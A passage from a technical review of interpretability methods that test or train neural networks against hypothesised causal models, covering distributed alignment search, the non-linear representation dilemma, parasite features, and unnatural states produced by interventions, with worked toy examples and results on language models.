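Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that if the two heads become identical, the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. Their proof relies on stages 1 and 2 returning the vector c unchanged. But their conclusion is about vectors and labels, and it doesn't guarantee that the sentences describe the classifier's reasons. The word scores could encode c in small numerical differences unrelated to the sentence's meaning, much as concept variables can leak information about an image.

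To test the explainer, the researchers changed c just enough to change the classifier's label and checked whether the explainer's label changed in the same way. The score combines this agreement with the share of usable outputs. Across four classifiers and three datasets, the full method scored higher than versions without the third and fourth terms in 10 of 12 cases. For one classifier of memes, the score rose from 40.7 to 51.5, but for another it fell from 45.2 to 25.1. All runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to chance.

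The explanations also became less like those people write, with a measure of word overlap falling from 0.55 to 0.13 in the worst case. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that some of this is a benefit, because a classifier's reasons may differ from a person's. For example, one classifier said a picture showed a storm, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". This could reveal a shortcut, which changing the picture's colours would test directly.

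Other explanations are harder to interpret. In one case, a classifier correctly labelled an antisemitic meme offensive, but the explanation mentioned stereotypes about Muslims. The classifier may have confused the two groups, or the explainer may have made the mistake.

### Uses on language models

Esponera and Cinà list two earlier uses of IIT on language models: training a smaller copy of BERT, and teaching information about individual characters to models that read text as word fragments. IIT tries to create a causal structure in the model, but recent work on larger models often leaves the weights unchanged and uses interchange interventions to look for a structure the model may already have. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, keeps the language model Llama fixed and learns which directions in its activations behave like a variable in a proposed algorithm. *Non-linear Interventions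 on Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar with a nonlinear transformation of the activations.

Some researchers do train large language models to follow a given causal graph, but they intervene on the model's written reasoning. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, want a model's instruction to affect its answer only through the reasoning it writes:

instruction → reasoning → answer

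One method trains the model on examples with altered reasoning, misleading instructions or no instruction, so that the answer depends more on the reasoning. When the model is in use, the method also blocks the answer from drawing directly on the instruction. This block removes the causal arrow from instruction to answer by design, as the architecture of Causal CGMs does with arrows, so the removal doesn't depend on how well training worked.

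*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) changes a step in the model's reasoning, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and penalises the model if its answer stays the same. This adds 8.7% overhead to training. The paper reports a better trade-off than other training methods between accuracy and how much the answer depends on the reasoning, which implies the two goals can still conflict.

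Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first would answer altered questions, rather than imposing a graph. They tested models with up to 235 billion parameters, far larger than those in the original IIT experiments. Training made a monitor's predictions 35 percentage points more accurate when the alterations involved cues that might sway the model, such as a hint about the user's opinion, but only 2 points more accurate for general alterations. The improvement also didn't extend to cues that discourage an answer.

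Intervening on text is easier than intervening on activations, because researchers can read the reasoning and don't have to decide which units encode it. But these methods treat the whole reasoning text, or a step in it, as the variable, and don't show what happens inside the network as it produces each word.

### Learning without a supplied causal model

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes self-interventional learning, which needs no causal model from the researcher. An automated procedure disables parts of a network, measures how much the output changes, and trains a separate model to predict the effects of untried interventions. Unlike IIT, this doesn't train the network to have any particular structure.

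Disabling parts one at a time can miss relations between them, so the procedure also disables pairs. If c(i) is the effect of disabling part i, the interaction between two parts is

J = c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j)

Suppose two parts are backups for each other. Disabling either one alone has no effect, but disabling both has an effect of 1, so J = 1. Tomaszewski calls this redundancy. If a function instead needs both parts, disabling one or both has an effect of 1, so J = −1, which Tomaszewski calls synergy.

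He tested the method on 20 artificial systems, each with 24 parts whose roles he knew but withheld from the learning procedure. The table shows how well the method ranked the true relations above the others (1 is best), compared with adding the effects of single parts. In a replaceable relation, a spare part can take over another part's function.

| Relation | Self-interventional learning | Adding single effects |
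|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Replaceable | 0.746 | 0.064 |
| Synergistic | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The method found many redundant and replaceable parts but failed to detect synergy. In a second test with 30 systems, increasing the number of disabled pairs from 4 to 56 reduced its average prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015. However, most pairs didn't interact much, and in the first test simple addition was more accurate over all the untried pairs, with an error of 0.004 compared with the method's 0.027.

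Tomaszewski also used predictions of this kind to choose repairs meant to make image classifiers more resistant to damage. On pictures of clothing, accuracy after damage was 0.55 percentage points higher than with the best repair found by trying repairs directly, using the same number of experiments. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a different network, the difference was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.37). Dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training, did 4.4 points better than the learned repairs.

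The method describes how parts of a network depend on one another, but doesn't give those parts recognisable names. A researcher could learn that units 7 and 12 are backups for each other without learning whether they respond to wings or beaks. IIT avoids this problem because the researcher names the variables before training starts.

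## Testing a trained network against a hypothesised causal model

To test whether a trained network follows a hypothesised causal model, researchers keep its weights fixed and search its activations for parts that behave like the model's variables. Interchange intervention training instead changes the weights until the network follows a chosen model. The standard method for testing is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed. DAS can find variables spread over many units, but it can also produce a false match when the network doesn't use the hypothesised model.

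### Distributed alignment search

The toy network described at the start has hidden units h₁ = a + b, h₂ = max(0, a − b) and h₃ = max(0, b − a). Its output, (h₁ − h₂ − h₃) / 2, is the smaller of its two non-negative inputs, a and b. To test whether the network computes this output from the inputs' sum and gap, we take (3, 5) as the base and (9, 3) as the source, and replace the base's gap with the source's. The base has a sum of 8 and the source has a gap of 6, so the causal model's output is (8 − 6) / 2 = 1.

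| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 5) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Source (9, 3) | 12 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Base with h₂ from the source | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Base with h₃ from the source | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Base with h₂ + h₃ from the source | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Swapping h₂ or h₃ alone gives the wrong answer. In the last row, we rotate the activations so that one coordinate is (h₂ + h₃)/√2 and another is (h₂ − h₃)/√2. We copy the first coordinate from the source, keep the second from the base, and rotate back. Swapping both units together would also work in this network, but in a larger one the same units would probably encode other variables too.

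DAS learns the rotation from data. More generally, an alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-expresses a network's activations in new coordinates. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and a swap then produces the state

ĥ = φ⁻¹((I − D)φ(h_b) + Dφ(h_s))

Here h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to be swapped and a 0 for the rest. The network continues its computation from ĥ. DAS chooses φ to minimise

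L(φ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y* | ĥ)

where y* is the causal model's answer after the same swap and N is the number of pairs. Only φ changes during training.

The original DAS uses a rotation, φ(h) = Rh. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs held out from training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) searched for variables in Llama this way and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which wrap around like the days of the week.

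### Telling two algorithms apart

DAS should be able to distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this on small networks that they had trained to use a known algorithm. The input consisted of six vectors, and the task was to report whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm computes the two brackets and combines them with "or". The other checks whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the remaining pairs matches, then combines the two results with "and". The researchers used interchange intervention training to put one algorithm's variables into a network's second layer, froze the network, and searched for both algorithms there. The percentages are approximate interchange intervention accuracies.

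| Algorithm the network learned | That algorithm, linear map | The other algorithm, linear map | Both algorithms, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brackets, then "or" | 100% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Two checks, then "and" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

DAS identified the right algorithm with a linear map, in this case a rotation or reflection. But both algorithms fitted almost perfectly when the map was flexible and non-linear, so the scores no longer showed which one the network had learned.

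The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between a network's activations and the causal model's variables to be linear. Researchers usually choose a linear map because they believe the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store concepts along straight directions in their activations. There is evidence against it in some cases, such as the work Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. A researcher who insists on linear maps may therefore miss a real variable, while one who allows any map may find variables that aren't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

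### Why an unrestricted map fits anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The result covers swaps whose values come from running real inputs. It assumes:

- **Countable inputs.** One could number all the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
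- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network already performs the task.

Most of these are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models whose vocabulary is too large for their activations, though earlier work found that this rarely prevents a model from producing a word.

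The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

1. **Give every input a code.** The map sends each naturally occurring state to new coordinates, each of which identifies the state by itself. There is room for this because the natural states are countable and the real numbers are not. Each coordinate therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.
2. **Find the combinations that only swaps produce.** If we swap a coordinate between inputs 5 and 12, the result contains the code for 12 in one place and the code for 5 in another. No single input produces this combination.
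3. **Choose what those combinations do.** The codes show which inputs took part in the swap, and therefore what the algorithm would answer. The inverse map sends the combination to an unused state of the network that produces that answer. There are always enough unused states, because every answer has uncountably many states that produce it.

The inverse map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It outputs a state that already leads to the right answer, so the network's own computation after the swap hardly matters.

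The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples or that it will give correct answers on new ones. In experiments with a simpler task, the input was four vectors, and the network had to report whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ had the same truth value. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that computes these two equalities dropped sharply in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the network stores them only in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, accuracy was close to 100% in every layer, and over 80% even for a network with random weights.

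But the non-linear map failed for an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was a copy of x₁. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues cut the training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, the map reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, which suggests that it could memorise a small set but not a large one. They found no two inputs with the same activations in samples of 1,280,000, so the problem was probably the map's limited capacity rather than lost information.

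### Untrained language models

Sutter, Minder and colleagues then tried a more realistic task. Given a text like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the language model should continue with "Juana". Their causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. They looked for this variable in four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

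Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the causal model fitted all four models almost perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. It fitted the two smallest somewhat less well after training than before. The researchers suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

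The untrained models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, because they can't do the task. If the source and the base are the same text, a swap returns the original state and the model's answer is as bad as before. The untrained models can therefore get a perfect score only because the tested pairs combine different texts, for which the map itself can supply the answer.

During training, simpler maps began to work. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps:

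| Alignment map | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and is nearly perfect only at the end |

The linear map's accuracy rose with the model's skill. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have the intuition that the model therefore learned a linear variable, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task. Most of the results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with five differently initialised models, but one model never learned the task and they could not find a good map for another.

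### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. They start with a thought experiment in which a language model correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Somebody then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

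Let q be the new neuron's value and n a direction that controls the verb. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. With some invented numbers, we can test the false hypothesis that men take "is" and women take "are". We rotate q and n by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate (q + n)/√2:

| State | q | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | is |
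| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap changes the verb to "are", although the model writes "is" for both sentences without the swap. Gender seems to control the verb only because the rotation combined two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

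A rotation can do this only if the separation between the inputs is large enough. If q were −1 or 1, the same swap would move n from −1 to 0, which is not enough to produce "are". A general linear map can amplify the difference. Suppose that each unit of difference in the separating direction moves the state by k units in the steering direction. The swap works if

(m + t) / 2d < k < e / w

The left side ensures that a swap between classes, such as masculine and feminine, crosses the boundary. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2d, and the state may have to move by m + t, where m is the state's largest natural distance from zero in the steering direction and t is the distance beyond which the output is certain. The right side ensures that a swap within a class doesn't change the output. Two inputs from the same class differ by at most w, and e is the smallest distance between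 a natural state and the boundary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that if such a k exists, some invertible linear map makes the false variable pass. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The proof also requires the network to give the hypothesised answer without intervention, which it doesn't do in the gender example. If we swap between two sentences about women, the verb remains "is", but the hypothesis predicts "are". In their experiment on this task, the researchers counted an unchanged verb as correct for such pairs, so they tested the false hypothesis less strictly than full causal abstraction requires.

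### Gender, addition and restaurant meals

Real models have no added neurons, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found directions that can serve the same purpose. Their maps rotate all the activations, then apply a linear transformation to just two coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

These maps worked well for the false rule about gender and verbs in Pythia-1B. The researchers also tested two other models, measuring how much a swap raised the probability of the intended verb relative to the other verb. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the maps raised this ratio about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation raised it about 13-fold and the maps 12-fold. Rotations may therefore have found parasite features too, although the researchers leave this open.

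The experiment on addition is more worrying than the one on gender, because its causal model comes from an established interpretability benchmark, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the verb. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The hypothesis is that it adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately and uses a third variable to record whether to carry a one. In one example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

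Earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded, and one could have taken this as evidence that Llama stores the carry in a form that rotations can't isolate. Three further tests suggest otherwise:

- **Mapping the coordinates.** The researchers moved states to many different points in the two learned coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For a real variable, the number of the subject in ordinary verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.
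- **Removing the coordinates.** Without them, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. If the ones digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so losing the carry should have done much more damage.
- **Testing absurd hypotheses.** The researchers trained maps to make the carry add or subtract other numbers, from 1 to 9. Every one succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, although there is no reason for a carry to change a sum by 3 or 7.

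The removal test is not conclusive by itself, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but together the tests are good evidence that this map found a parasite feature. They don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, which might be stored non-linearly.

In another test, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". A map was trained to make the topic control the label, with entertainment positive and food negative. On new words, swapping the topic but keeping the adjectives, which should determine the sentiment, made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other.

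Aleksandar Makelov and others had already described a similar problem: illusions in which a swap combines a direction that the rest of the network ignores with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that using an ignored direction doesn't by itself make an explanation false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept this point and object instead to combining causally unrelated directions. They have no general definition of "causally unrelated" inside a network, but they offer sufficient conditions, such as the two directions representing unrelated concepts like gender and verb number.

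### States the network never reaches

The successful swap in the toy network produced h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 4. No input can produce this combination, because a − b and b − a can't both be positive. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent representations and ask when they undermine an explanation.

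Unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose a class's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the highest gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured the effect in language models for Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and a method that adds the average difference between two groups of activations. In all three cases, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other.

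Some of these differences are harmless. The toy network's output depends on h₂ and h₃ only through their sum, so it makes no difference that the combination 2 and 4 never occurs. The swap correctly shows that the sum matters, but it would be misleading as evidence about what h₂ and h₃ normally do individually.

In other cases, an unnatural state can activate a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four activations, x₁ to x₄, that feed into three units:

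- u₁ := max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ := max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ := max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural states. We turn B into A by adding the difference between the classes' average states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
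| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes have the expected result, but the first works only through u₃, which is zero for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the intervention had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

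An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the first change in the table, the network outputs C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas natural states would require a signal above 1.25. An experiment with only weak signals would miss this difference, and nobody can test every context.

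### Keeping swaps close to natural states

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they collect natural states in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce. The average of these states, h_CL, is the target:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is L(φ) + εL_CL, where ε sets the strength of the penalty. In a test of Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small ε brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

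They also tried applying the penalty only to the coordinates assigned to variables. On artificial data with ten classes, they trained one map with the usual DAS loss and another with the penalty alone. Both were over 99% accurate, but the penalty reduced the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. The penalty also helped when they trained a map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across these runs, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

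The average of several natural states may not be natural. In the toy network, a sum of 8 and a gap of 6 can come from the state (8, 6, 0) or (8, 0, 6). Their average is (8, 3, 3), which is impossible, like the state the swap produced. Grant and colleagues also warn that smaller differences don't guarantee that a swap avoids normally silent parts of the network. They have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

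### Which checks answer which objections

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the lookup tables in the theorem, and it let DAS distinguish the two known algorithms, but researchers may miss variables stored non-linearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this limitation by learning a non-linear transformation. However, high accuracy is then weaker evidence that the network implements the hypothesised model, because a flexible enough map could also achieve it on an untrained model.

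Testing on new inputs is a more direct answer to the theorem. In their main experiment on Pythia, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When they tested on entirely new names, even non-linear maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfectly accurate and a linear one reasonably accurate. Comparing with an untrained network on new names would therefore have exposed the false result. Researchers who trained simple classifiers to read concepts from activations had earlier faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They proposed several ways to measure it but never agreed on one.

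Testing on new inputs doesn't expose parasite features, however. The sentiment map worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data because the model also separates food from entertainment for new words. Checks that target the suspected variable are more useful. Researchers can remove its coordinates and see whether the model still performs the task, or try to make the same coordinates control something absurd.

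The penalty for unnatural states might catch some parasite features. In the gender example, every natural state for a singular feminine subject leads to "is", so pulling swapped states towards these would work against a map that produces "are". The penalty might not help with addition. When the swap changes 91 to 81, the target would be an average of states from sums such as 40 + 41. Those states lead to 81, and a parasitic map could move the swapped state towards them. Neither group has tested the penalty on parasite features.
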